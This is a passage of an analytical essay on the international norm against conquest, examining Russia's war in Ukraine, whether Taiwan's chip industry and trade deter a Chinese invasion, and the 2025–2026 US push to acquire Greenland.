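Sanctions have meanwhile become a bargaining tool in the peace talks. In October 2026 the United States agreed to let Russia sell more than 2.25 million barrels of diesel, about three days' worth of its usual exports. American envoys told Ukrainian officials that this might bring Moscow back to negotiations, according to a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, *Путін не піде на переговори без решти Донбасу* (2026) ("Putin won't negotiate without the rest of Donbas"). A source close to the Kremlin said that Putin would negotiate only after getting the remaining 11 percent of Donbas. Russian delegates came to Abu Dhabi a month later but made the same territorial demand.

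*Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (Nowakowsky, 2026) reports that European governments are working on a way to restore sanctions if Russia breaks a settlement. The mechanism addresses the commitment problem that Russia might break a settlement once it has rebuilt its army, so the threat to restore sanctions has to remain believable for years. That is difficult for the EU because all 27 members normally have to agree to impose sanctions. A snapback would deter Russia more if sanctions returned automatically unless a majority voted to stop them.

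### The UN votes and the change in Washington

UN General Assembly votes show how many governments will publicly object to a conquest, although the Assembly cannot order a state to leave occupied territory. In March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, 100 states voted for a resolution upholding Ukraine's borders, 11 voted against it and 58 abstained. In March 2022, 141 states voted to condemn the invasion and five voted against. That October, 143 voted to declare Russia's four new annexations invalid, and five again voted against.

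In the UN General Assembly, 100 states voted to reject Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, and 143 voted to reject its annexation of four more Ukrainian regions in 2022. The increase suggests that governments object much more to a large war than to a seizure with few deaths, as O'Mahoney and Altman would expect. It also reflects the size of the claim, because the four regions together cover about four times the area of Crimea, which is about 27,000 square kilometres.

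On 24 February 2025, the third anniversary of the invasion, Ukraine and European governments proposed a resolution in the UN General Assembly that again called on Russia to withdraw. It passed, but only 93 states voted in favour, with 18 against and 65 abstaining. The United States had supported the earlier resolutions but voted against this one, alongside Russia, Belarus and North Korea. The United States had also proposed its own text, which called for a quick end to the conflict without blaming Russia. After the Assembly added European amendments, the United States abstained on its own resolution. The Security Council adopted the unamended American version the same day by ten votes to none, with five European members abstaining.

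The American diplomats argued that another condemnation would make peace harder to negotiate, not that Russia had a right to Ukrainian land. The rule itself therefore survived the vote, but the United States, which had done most to enforce it, no longer wanted to apply it in this case. Other governments may have abstained for the same reason, or to avoid a quarrel with Washington, so the fall from 143 votes to 93 does not mean that 50 governments now accepted conquest.

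Rivalry with the United States may also weaken the norm, the legal scholar Monica Hakimi argues in Columbia Law School's *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law*. American power helped secure the ban on annexation, so rivals who want to reduce that power may see defending the ban as helping Washington. China has long insisted on the territorial integrity of states, but Hakimi thinks its opposition to annexation now comes second to its contest with the United States. If Washington also stopped defending the ban, the norm would lose support from both the United States and its rivals.

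Ukraine's supporters have added a penalty aimed at individuals. In June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, agreed to set up a Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression, which could try the leaders who planned and launched the war. The International Criminal Court can prosecute war crimes in Ukraine, but it cannot prosecute Russian leaders for the invasion itself because Russia never joined the court.

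The tribunal's statute bars it from trying a president, prime minister or foreign minister who is still in office, so for now it cannot try Vladimir Putin, its most important potential defendant. This gives a leader who fears prosecution another reason to stay in power. Negotiators can also agree to drop the trials as part of a peace deal, and the American draft of November 2025 offered an amnesty to everybody involved in the war. The threat of prosecution is more likely to affect generals and ministers, who may one day want to travel or serve under a different government.

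### Fazal's warning, and the case against it

Fazal's argument in *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* starts from the idea that a direct challenge to a norm is the best test of its strength. The coalition that freed Kuwait reinforced the norm against conquest. Fazal wrote that if the world accepted the annexation of all of Ukraine without an effective response, the damage to the norm would be severe and perhaps fatal.

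Ukraine survived, and other states helped it to fight. But Fazal's 2025 worry, in the essay excerpted by RealClearWorld, still applies, because Russia could keep part of Ukraine and win recognition for it. Recognition would change what a conqueror can expect to win. A state that holds land without legal title has to keep defending its claim, and outsiders who want to trade or invest there face legal risks. A state with title could start to treat the war as finished. If Russia won recognition, other governments with claims on their neighbours' land would see that a long enough war can end in legal ownership.

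The terms of a settlement matter as well as the location of the front line. A ceasefire that left Russia in control of Ukrainian land without recognition of its sovereignty would resemble the situation in northern Cyprus. If Ukraine signed a treaty ceding the land, the damage to the norm would be greater, because conquerors acquired territory before 1945 through treaties signed under the pressure of invasion. Redrawing the boundaries of Donetsk and Luhansk would have the same effect if the new boundaries then became an international border, even though it might look like a technical compromise.

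One war is limited evidence about the norm's durability. Altman's data show that states kept seizing parts of other countries throughout the period when the norm was supposedly strong, and the norm survived. A government considering an invasion will also care much more about its own prospects than about Russia's. China, for example, can learn little from Russia's experience in Donetsk about whether its ships could cross the Taiwan Strait. Governments that do draw lessons from Ukraine will consider the casualties as well as the land Russia seized.

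In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish disputes over whether a norm applies to a particular case from disputes over whether the norm is right at all, and argue that the second kind does more damage. Putin's claim about "historical Russia" belongs to the first kind, because he denies that Russia is taking another country's land and does not challenge the rule against doing so. A president who openly claimed a right to take foreign land would do the norm more harm. However, a neighbour could make a historical claim against almost any border, so a rule with an exception for such claims would protect very few countries.

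The strongest evidence for Fazal's worry is that Russia faced modest consequences for annexing Crimea and invaded Ukraine again eight years later. No wave of similar annexations by other states followed in those eight years. This suggests that a lenient settlement would be most dangerous for Ukraine and Russia's other neighbours, and that its effect on distant disputes would be smaller and much harder to predict. A would-be conqueror comparing the two invasions might also conclude that Russia's mistake in 2022 was starting a long war, and try to repeat 2014 instead.

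### What a square kilometre costs

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, estimates territorial changes from photographs and videos whose locations it can confirm. Its figures and Ukraine's count of Russian casualties together give a rough estimate of how many casualties Russia suffers for each square kilometer it gains.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 5, 2024* (2024) gives a figure of about 53 Russian soldiers lost for each square kilometre taken in autumn 2024. The figures for October 2026 come from Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026), and those for November come from Smart and Pfarrer's *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (2026). The last column for 2026 shows casualties divided by the land Russian troops seized or consolidated, without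 subtracting land they lost elsewhere.

| Period | Russian casualties | Land taken (sq km) | Casualties per sq km taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–November 2024 | 125,800 | 2,356 | 53 |
| October 2026 | 54,400 | 140 | 389 |
| November 2026 | 68,104 | 197 | 346 |

Russian casualties per square kilometre captured rose about six- or sevenfold in two years. The net figures were worse for Russia because Ukraine was also retaking land. Russia lost 27 square kilometres overall in October and gained just under 20 in November, which works out at more than 3,400 casualties for each square kilometre of net gain.

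Other analysts disagree about whether Russia is gaining any land. Axe (2026), in *Russia Is Losing In Ukraine. Three Numbers Explain Why*, cites one mapper who found a net Russian gain of 6 square miles (about 16 square kilometres) since August, and a group that found a loss of 100 square miles (about 260 square kilometres) over three months. The differences are large compared with the monthly totals but tiny compared with Ukraine's area, and by all these estimates the front has nearly stopped moving.

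The casualty figures are less certain. They come from Ukraine, which has an interest in exaggerating them, and EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026) notes that Ukraine's bulletins do not separate the dead from the wounded. However, h.ua's *Листопад 2026 року став рекордним місяцем втрат російської армії* (2026) ("November 2026 was a record month for Russian army losses") reports that estimates by Western governments and counts based on drone footage put the November total at almost 70,000. Many of these soldiers were killed or wounded while defending, so the table does not show the losses from attacking alone.

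Russia's slow advance and high casualties help to explain why Putin demands the land in Donbas that his army has not taken, which is about 5,800 square kilometres, or 11 percent of the region. By Ukraine's count, Russia suffered about 449,000 casualties in the first 11 months of 2026 and took 1,700 square kilometres, or about 264 casualties per square kilometre. At that rate, taking the rest of Donbas would require more than three years and about 1.5 million casualties, nearly as many as Ukraine has counted since 2022.

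If Russia had really taken 6,500 square kilometres, the same calculation would give ten months and about 400,000 casualties. If Putin believed the army's figures, he could see good reason to keep fighting, while Ukraine, believing its own, would see no reason to give the land away. Better battlefield information might therefore make a settlement easier, if the people who had it were willing to tell Putin.

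### Whether drones favour the defender

Drones have made it very dangerous to move anywhere near the front. A tank that leaves cover may have only minutes before a drone finds it, so neither army can easily gather enough vehicles for a breakthrough. Axe credits 25,000 drones with killing or maiming 2,000 Russians a day. Russia has responded by sending soldiers forward in very small groups, which slip between Ukrainian positions and wait for others to join them. The retired Ukrainian colonel Konstantin Mashovets, quoted in Grenada Chronicle's *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026), says that Ukrainian troops have become better at finding these infiltrators, and that Russia can now advance only where it can keep up an almost continuous flow of them.

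Drones only partly explain why Russia's advance slowed. Both armies already had huge numbers of them in autumn 2024, when Russia was taking 26 square kilometres a day. Minefields, artillery and Russia's difficulty in finding recruits also contributed. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, judges it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in Donbas has run out of strength, but records that Ukraine gained no ground in the last week of November.

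Drones seem to favour the army holding the ground, which is often the conqueror. Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023 failed against minefields and prepared Russian positions, and its drones have not enabled it to retake the land lost since 2022. A country that seizes territory quickly can therefore use drones to keep it. This makes a long invasion less attractive but a fait accompli more so, as long as the attacker can finish before the defender's drones are in place.

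A surprise attack can still take territory quickly. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed a lightly guarded part of the Russian border and took roughly 1,000 square kilometres of the Kursk region in a few weeks. Russia needed until the following spring to recover most of it, with help from North Korean soldiers. The front in Donetsk is so hard to cross because two large armies have spent years fortifying it, whereas most borders are more lightly guarded, as the one at Kursk was.

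Drones also let an attacker hurt a country without taking any of its territory. According to the Grenada Chronicle, Russia launched about 1,960 drones at Ukrainian cities in one week. Ukraine says it stops 83 percent of them, which would still let more than 300 through. Russian strikes have hit bridges across the Dnipro in Kyiv and killed dozens of civilians. These strikes fit Gartzke's prediction about attacks on civilians, but they have not yet made Ukraine give up Donbas.

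### When one side has much better AI

Most drones in Ukraine have needed a human pilot and a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Both armies have therefore added software that recognises a target and steers the drone through the last part of its flight after the link fails. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, so a task that had taken eight or nine drones needed only one or two.

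Neither side has kept such an advantage for long. Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones guided by fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed, and Ukraine soon copied them. The stalemate is therefore evidence about war between armies with similar technology. Drones helped Azerbaijan when it attacked Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 because the Armenian side had few good ones. Azerbaijan had modern Turkish and Israeli drones, while the Armenian side relied on mostly Soviet-era air defences that could not stop them. In 44 days, Azerbaijan retook much of the territory it had lost earlier.

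An advantage in AI could suddenly defeat a defence that looks impossible to break. Suppose attackers have to cross ten kilometres under drones, which kill or wound a fifth of the remaining attackers in each kilometre. About 11 percent get across. Now suppose the attackers have software that can find the drone operators and jam or destroy three-quarters of the defender's drones, cutting losses to 5 percent per kilometre. About 60 percent then get across, more than five times as many, although the risk in each kilometre is only four times lower.

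The attacker might also replace its soldiers with machines. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had taken a Russian position and captured soldiers using only drones and ground robots. An army that could do this routinely would lose machines instead of people when it took land, and the 346 casualties per square kilometre in the table would no longer be a good measure of the losses conquest involves. The army would still need enough robots to hold the land, and a defender with similar machines could destroy them as fast as they arrived.

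A weak defender could borrow better AI from a partner, and software is much quicker to send than tanks. Ukraine has relied on American satellite intelligence to find targets and on Starlink, an American company's satellite network, to connect its units. But partners can also withdraw such help quickly. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to put pressure on its government. If AI became the most important part of a country's defence, the supplier could weaken that defence in the middle of a war just by cutting off access.

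## Taiwan: whether trade and chips deter an invasion

Almost every government accepts that Ukraine is a state, so Russia's invasion was plainly an attack on another country. Taiwan is a harder case because, although it has its own elected government, army and currency, only about a dozen governments have formal diplomatic relations with it. It also matters far more to the world economy than Ukraine does, because its factories make most of the world's advanced computer chips. If the norm against conquest protects Taiwan less than it protects most places, deterring an invasion may depend more on trade.

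### Whether the norm covers Taiwan

China ceded Taiwan to Japan in 1895. Japan gave it up after the Second World War, but the 1951 peace treaty did not name a new owner. By then the losing side in China's civil war had moved its government there and still claimed to rule the mainland. In 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, which has never governed Taiwan but regards it as Chinese territory. Beijing therefore calls the dispute an internal matter. On that view, an invasion would finish a civil war and, like Azerbaijan's recovery of Nagorno-Karabakh, would not be a conquest.

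One weakness of the comparison is that other governments agreed that Nagorno-Karabakh belonged to Azerbaijan, whereas many have deliberately avoided saying who owns Taiwan. The United States, for example, "acknowledges" China's position that Taiwan is part of China without endorsing it.

These governments avoid the problem by objecting to coercion, which they can do without deciding whether Taiwan is a state. The G7 group of rich democracies opposes any unilateral attempt to change the status quo by force or coercion. A 1979 American law treats any non-peaceful attempt to settle Taiwan's future, including an embargo, as a threat to peace in the western Pacific. *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) reports that the European Commission uses similar language and says the EU would defend its interests.

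The UN's response to North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 is a precedent for treating a line between rival governments like a border. Neither Korea was a UN member, and the Soviet Union called the fighting a civil war, but the Security Council declared the attack a breach of the peace and asked members to help South Korea. It could do so only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings, and China would be present to veto a resolution about Taiwan.

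The status quo formula is also less useful once an invasion has succeeded. Most governments already recognise Beijing as China's only government, so they would have little recognition left to withhold. By early 2025, about 70 governments had endorsed "all efforts" by China to achieve unification, without adding that these must be peaceful. In most of the cases O'Mahoney studied where governments accepted a seizure, there was doubt about whether the rule applied, and there would be much doubt about whether it applied to Taiwan.

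Even a country that relies on the norm can be reluctant to help Taiwan. Cyprus routinely vetoes EU discussion of the island. Leonard says Cyprus fears setting a precedent for its own dispute with Turkey, presumably because support for one unrecognised government might help another.

### The claim that modern wealth cannot be looted

The British writer Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquering a rich country had become pointless. Such a country's wealth depended on credit and contracts, which an invader would destroy by plundering. If the invader respected private property, its own citizens would gain nothing. Germany had annexed Alsace-Lorraine in 1871, but the farms and factories there still had private owners, and the average German was no richer for it. The First World War did not refute this argument, because Angell had not said that war would not happen, but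 it did show that governments may fight anyway.

Richard Rosecrance made a similar case in *The Rise of the Trading State* (1986). Japan and West Germany had failed to secure markets and raw materials by conquest, and then grew rich after 1945 by exporting. Brooks added in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999) that companies now spread production over many countries, so an invader that captures one country gets only part of a production chain. He argued that this has greatly reduced the benefits of conquering the most advanced countries. Gartzke argued in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that development makes territory less worth fighting for, since skill and capital are harder to take by force than land.

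The argument that trade and chips deter an invasion combines two claims. One is that a conqueror loses its trade with everyone else, and the other is that it cannot make much use of an advanced economy after capturing it. Either claim could be false even if the other is true. Russia's war in Ukraine showed that a government may accept the loss of trade. German-occupied Europe is the best test of whether an invader can exploit what it captures.

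### What Germany took from occupied Europe

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Liberman examined the German occupations of both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, Japan's empire and Soviet control of eastern Europe. The book concludes that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and forcing people to cooperate. Development can even help the occupier, because people in an industrial city depend on wages, food deliveries and electricity that the occupier can cut off, while subsistence farmers can hide more easily.

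France was the largest source of money. After France's defeat in 1940, Germany charged it for the supposed cost of the occupation but spent much of the payment on weapons and civilian goods. The amounts below are from White's *The Long Shadow of Vichy*.

| Year | French payments (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
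| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 27.9% |

Adjusted for inflation, the payments came to 111 percent of France's 1939 GDP. With the goods that German troops looted at the start, the total was 147 percent. Prussia and its allies had demanded about 25 percent of GDP after beating France in 1871. The annual shares of GDP are probably somewhat too high, because official GDP left out the black market. If that market added a fifth to the economy, the 1943 share falls from 55.5 to about 46 percent. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* estimates that the payments were as burdensome as a 16 percent cut in consumption for 20 years.

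The Netherlands, like France, delivered between a third and a half of its industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered about a tenth. Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War* attributes such differences to politics, since Denmark was also an advanced economy. Foreign funds covered a quarter to a third of Germany's total war costs. Liberman considered it a conservative estimate that a captured economy is worth half as much as a committed ally's.

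This evidence refutes the strong claim that nobody can loot an industrial country, but it does not show that Germany profited from the war. Its conquests helped to create the coalition that defeated it. *Vassals can be good for you*, a 1996 review in Times Higher Education, called Liberman's answer so heavily qualified that it was "almost abstract". Four years was also too short to show whether an occupied economy would keep inventing. Germany mostly wanted trucks, aircraft, coal and food, which French workers already knew how to produce.

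Cooperation also depended on expectations. White notes that Germany needed few troops to keep order in France because most officials and much of the public believed it had won and would dominate Europe for good. Taiwanese engineers' cooperation would probably depend on a similar judgement. They would have reason to stall or hide if they expected the United States to rescue them, but many might go back to work if they thought the war was over.

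An invader can seize some kinds of knowledge too. In October 1946 Soviet forces moved more than 2,000 German specialists, many of them rocket engineers, to the Soviet Union. With their help, Soviet engineers had built and launched a copy of Germany's V-2 missile by 1948. The Soviets then used the Germans less and less and sent most of them home in the 1950s. Coercion worked for transferring an existing design, but this case is much weaker evidence about whether captive engineers would keep improving a technology that changes every two years.

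### What an invader would capture

Taiwan's chip industry is centred on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other firms design. Analysts usually credit Taiwan with making about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, but the share depends on which chips they count as advanced. A 2024 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group used a wider category, processor chips from every generation below 10 nanometres. It put Taiwan's share of world capacity at 69 percent in 2022 and predicted it would fall to 47 percent by 2032.

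The "silicon shield" is the hope that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from invasion, because China would not want to destroy a supply of chips it needs and other countries would have a strong reason to defend the island. This is plausible, but it cannot explain why China held back for most of the time since 1949, when the width of the strait and the American navy kept its troops away. China shelled Taiwanese-held islands in the 1950s, before TSMC opened in 1987, and fired missiles into waters near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, when the company was far less important than it is today. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is also much older than TSMC, so chips are unlikely to be the main reason it wants the island.

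If China captured the factories, called fabs, it would have trouble running them. The most advanced fabs print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and needs regular service. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC can disable the machines remotely. The fabs also need Japanese chemicals, American software and new designs from foreign customers. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because an invasion would leave its factories inoperable.

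Taiwan also imports more than 95 percent of its energy, so even a blockade without a landing could stop chip production within weeks. A fab that loses power can ruin the chips in progress.

Two US-based scholars, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed in 2021 that Taiwan should threaten to destroy its chip fabs if China invaded. Taiwan's defence minister said in 2023 that the armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing them up. The threat would be hard to believe in any case, since carrying it out would ruin the people it was meant to protect. It would also do little to deter a government that wanted the island for reasons other than chips.

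Some of Taiwan's chip industry would still be useful to China after an invasion. Fabs that make older chips depend less on EUV machines, and China could supply more of their equipment itself. Captured engineers could also teach Chinese companies a good deal, but China can hire such people without a war. Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director, has been co-chief executive of China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, since 2017.

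### Who would pay for a war

Leonard reports a Bloomberg Economics estimate that if the United States and China went to war over Taiwan, world GDP would be more than 8 percent lower in the first year and the EU would lose about $2 trillion. Germany's economy would shrink by about 14 percent, roughly twice as much as China's or America's. Raymond Greene heads the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy. In Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026), he warns that a conflict could cost more than the Second World War. American diplomats have an interest in making a war sound ruinous. Bloomberg's estimate is more useful because it shows how the losses would be distributed.

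Liberman's evidence allows a rough comparison of what China would lose and what it could gain from an invasion. China's economy produces about $20 trillion a year, so a 7 percent fall would cost it about $1.4 trillion. Taiwan produces about $900 billion. If China could extract 37 percent of that, the share Germany took from France in 1941 and 1942, it would gain about $330 billion a year. At that rate, China would need more than four years to make up the first year's loss, or more than eight if the war halved Taiwan's output. These figures leave out the cost of the fighting and any trade that China lost in later years.

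On these figures, an invasion would cost China far more than it gained, even if China were as successful an occupier as Germany was in France. But Bloomberg's scenario assumes that the United States fights. If China took the island quickly and nobody resisted, its losses could be much smaller. The economic deterrent therefore depends partly on the military one.

As with Russian gas, the prospect of losses may deter customers from sanctioning the attacker instead of deterring the attack. Germany would have twice as much to lose as China, relative to its size, so it would have equally strong reasons to prevent a war and to end sanctions soon after one began. In one simulation that Leonard describes, European officials thought their economies could cope if Taiwan's chip exports fell by half. Participants representing Taiwan and the United States told them that the United States would get all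 the remaining chips because Taiwan relies on American military support.

### Why AI raises the stakes

TSMC's fabs in Taiwan make most of the chips that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models, including chips designed by Nvidia and Google. As AI takes on more economic and military work, control of those fabs becomes more valuable and their loss more damaging. A carmaker that runs out of chips stops making cars, but a shortage of AI chips could hold back every industry that depends on AI.

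Whether the prospect of losing Taiwan's chip fabs makes war less likely depends on which side would suffer more from the loss. Suppose the United States and its partners add 10 million AI chips a year, 9 million of them from Taiwan, while China adds 2 million of its own. If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, the United States and its partners would add 1 million a year and China would still add 2 million. China could lose a great deal of money and still gain relative power. A government that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive lead in AI might find that attractive, even if it had no hope of using the fabs.

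These numbers are invented, and existing stocks of chips matter as well as annual output. The United States would start such a war with far more AI chips than China and could keep using them for years. But the example shows why the value of Taiwan's chips to the rest of the world doesn't reliably protect the island. China could find it worthwhile to destroy the chip supply because its enemy needs it.

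New plants abroad weaken this motive. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to the $265 billion it had already committed to the United States. Its site near Phoenix, Arizona, is due to have 12 fabs and a research hub. At least two will work on packaging, the step that joins several pieces of silicon into one processor. In 2025, advanced chips made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for this step. If half of the American side's 10 million chips a year came from outside Taiwan, destroying the island's fabs would leave the American side with 5 million a year against China's 2 million.

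But the Arizona plants would also give Washington less reason to defend Taiwan, though perhaps not soon. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, argued in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026) that the Arizona expansion would not catch up with the island. TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026) ("Economy minister: TSMC to build 16 plants in Taiwan, more than the US can ever match") reports that Kung counted 16 TSMC plants under construction or planned in Taiwan, including packaging capacity. Kung spoke in July, before the latest announcement, but those 16 are in addition to Taiwan's existing fabs, while the 12 in Arizona include those already running.

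China's own chip industry could weaken the deterrent effect of Taiwan's. SMIC has made fairly advanced chips without EUV machines, but at higher cost and several years behind TSMC. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, although it had not yet produced working chips. The fewer chips China needs from Taiwan, the less it loses if an invasion stops production there. It also has less to gain from seizing the fabs, though that was probably never its main aim.

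American export controls have pushed China towards self-sufficiency. In April 2025 Washington stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits, but it allowed sales again that summer. In January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case. Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia chips, so it seems to value independence from American suppliers more than access to their chips.

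*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) argues that war can result when a powerful state limits what a growing rival can buy or sell. Japan, for example, got most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off supplies in 1941, and it then attacked the Dutch East Indies to get oil there. Dutch crews wrecked many of the wells, but by 1943 production was back to about three-quarters of its pre-war level. China could not repair the EUV machines in Taiwan's chip factories without ASML's help, so a cut-off from chips gives it less reason to seize the supply than Japan had. The cut-off still removes one reason to keep the peace, because if China already can't buy Taiwan's best chips, a war would not cut off its access to them.

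### When machines do most of the work

The claim that modern wealth is hard to loot assumes that people produce most of it. If machines did most of the work, including mental work, more of a country's income would come from power stations, mines, land and data centres, which, unlike workers, cannot flee or go on strike.

Suppose workers earn 60 percent of a country's income, and land and machines earn the rest. A conqueror can take a quarter of what workers earn and four-fifths of everything else, so it gets 47 percent of the total. If AI cuts the workers' share to 10 percent, the conqueror gets about 75 percent.

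Capable AI could make up for missing engineers. Much of TSMC's expertise lies with staff who have spent years adjusting its machines. An AI system that could learn the same skills from the equipment and records would make a captured fab more useful. However, it would also help China improve its own fabs, which would be a much cheaper way to get chips than an invasion.

A conqueror could exploit data centres more easily than fabs because they don't need a constant supply of foreign parts. The owners could erase their AI models within minutes, but the conqueror could run its own models on the captured chips. It could also take home the equipment, such as a rack of Nvidia's 2025 AI servers, which weighs about 1.5 tonnes and costs roughly $3 million. Owners could try to prevent this with chips that stop working when they are moved or lose contact with a licensing server, but such locks are not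 standard. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no "kill switches" and should not have them, because hackers might exploit them.

If reliable locks cut what a conqueror could take from land and machines by four-fifths, the conqueror's share of the total in the earlier example would drop from 75 percent to about 21 percent. But locks can't protect farmland or copper deposits, and a conqueror with strong AI might break the locks. Captured chips age quickly, and to replace them the conqueror would need the international supply chain that its invasion had disrupted, unless it already had its own.

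For that reason, self-sufficiency may matter more than the amount of loot. AI that can design substitutes and run factories cheaply would let a large country make more of what it now imports. It would still gain from trade, since no country has every mineral, but an embargo would hurt it less. Liberman expected wars of conquest to be more likely in a protectionist world, because countries that already trade little have less to lose. China, the United States and Russia are big enough to become much more self-sufficient. Taiwan is too small to do the same, so it would still depend on other countries when they no longer depended much on it.

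Building an AI economy requires huge numbers of chips, and nobody can yet make the best ones without suppliers in several countries. That could take a long time to change. During the build-up, trade may restrain the leading powers more than it does today. The danger comes later, if one of them can carry out every stage of chip production at home.

### How soon an invasion might come

American officials think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Xi Jinping told the Chinese military to be ready by 2027, but an anti-corruption campaign has disrupted its preparations. The seven-member commission that runs the armed forces is down to two active members, one of them Xi. Beijing also wants to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election, which could bring in a friendlier government.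 If the ruling Democratic Progressive Party wins a fourth term, the officials expect the danger to grow. In March, US intelligence agencies judged that China did not then plan to invade in 2027 and would prefer to gain control without force.

The officials gave mainly military and political reasons and did not mention chips or the norm. One also said China had learned from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that it must win quickly. The cost of a war may still be part of why China prefers to avoid one, but if trade were the main restraint, a purge of generals and a Taiwanese election would not affect the timing so much.

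Others are more worried about China's growing strength. *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026) points to civilian ferries that China has modified to launch armoured vehicles, and to equipment for landing troops without a port. On 5 December 2026 Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, said China was becoming more confident that it could take Taiwan. *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (Altman, 2026) quotes him as saying that China had added more than 30 warships, 200 fighters and 800 ballistic missiles in 18 months. Paparo also played down 2027 as a deadline. The two assessments are compatible because China can be getting stronger without having decided to attack.

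Politics in Taiwan and Washington could raise or lower the odds of an invasion. *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (Ha 2026) reports that the ruling party made gains in Taiwan's recent local elections but failed to unseat opposition mayors in key cities. Beijing can therefore still hope for a different government in 2028. President Trump has held back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion and called it a "negotiating chip". If Beijing concludes that the United States would not fight, it will also expect to lose less in a war.

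China could meanwhile seize a smaller territory, such as Pratas, a remote island that Taiwan controls in the South China Sea. On 17 January 2026 a Chinese military drone flew over Pratas for a few minutes, the first to enter Taiwanese airspace there. Leonard writes that EU officials had rehearsed such an incident three years earlier but had no response when it happened. Pratas has a small garrison, no permanent civilian population and no chip factories. China could seize it without interrupting the chip supply, and foreign governments would then have to decide whether to risk that supply by punishing China.

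## Greenland: when the norm's chief enforcer makes the claim

Small territories like Pratas are safer if a would-be conqueror expects outsiders to punish an attack. Since 1945 the most important outsider has usually been the United States, but in 2025 and 2026 it demanded Greenland, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark with about 56,000 people. Denmark is an American ally in NATO and lost more than 40 soldiers fighting alongside American troops in Afghanistan.

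### From threats to a defence agreement

Donald Trump first proposed buying Greenland in 2019. Shortly before returning to office in January 2025, he called American ownership "an absolute necessity" and refused to rule out military or economic pressure to get it. Danish and Greenlandic leaders replied that the island was not for sale. In December 2025 Trump appointed a special envoy, Jeff Landry, who said he would work to make Greenland part of the United States.

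The dispute became a crisis the next month, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. His capture made threats against other countries easier to believe. The White House then said Trump was discussing ways to acquire Greenland, including using the military (Rasmussen and Jacobsen, 2026, *Greenland Parliament Ratifies Security Deal Agreed With Trump*). Trump told the New York Times, "I don't need international law."

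From 14 January Denmark sent more soldiers to Greenland, and several European allies sent small contingents. Trump responded by threatening eight European countries with a 10 percent tariff from 1 February, rising to 25 percent in June unless Denmark agreed to sell Greenland. On 21 January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he ruled out using force. Later that day he met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, announced the "framework of a future deal" and dropped the tariff threat.

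After months of negotiation, the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed a defence agreement on 22 September. Trump claimed that it gave the United States "permanent control over security" in Greenland, but as Sutherland (2026) notes in *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark*, it stopped short of the takeover he had wanted. Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Denmark's parliament approved it on 19 November by 109 votes to none, after which it needed only a diplomatic note to take effect (Inquisitr's *Denmark's parliament backs US-Greenland security pact 109-0* (2026)).

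Trump has not clearly given up the claim. In July he repeated that the United States should control Greenland. At the signing he did not answer when reporters asked whether he had ruled out acquiring it, according to ABC News' *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement to bolster Arctic security after prolonged tensions* (2026).

### Which ways of gaining Greenland the norm forbids

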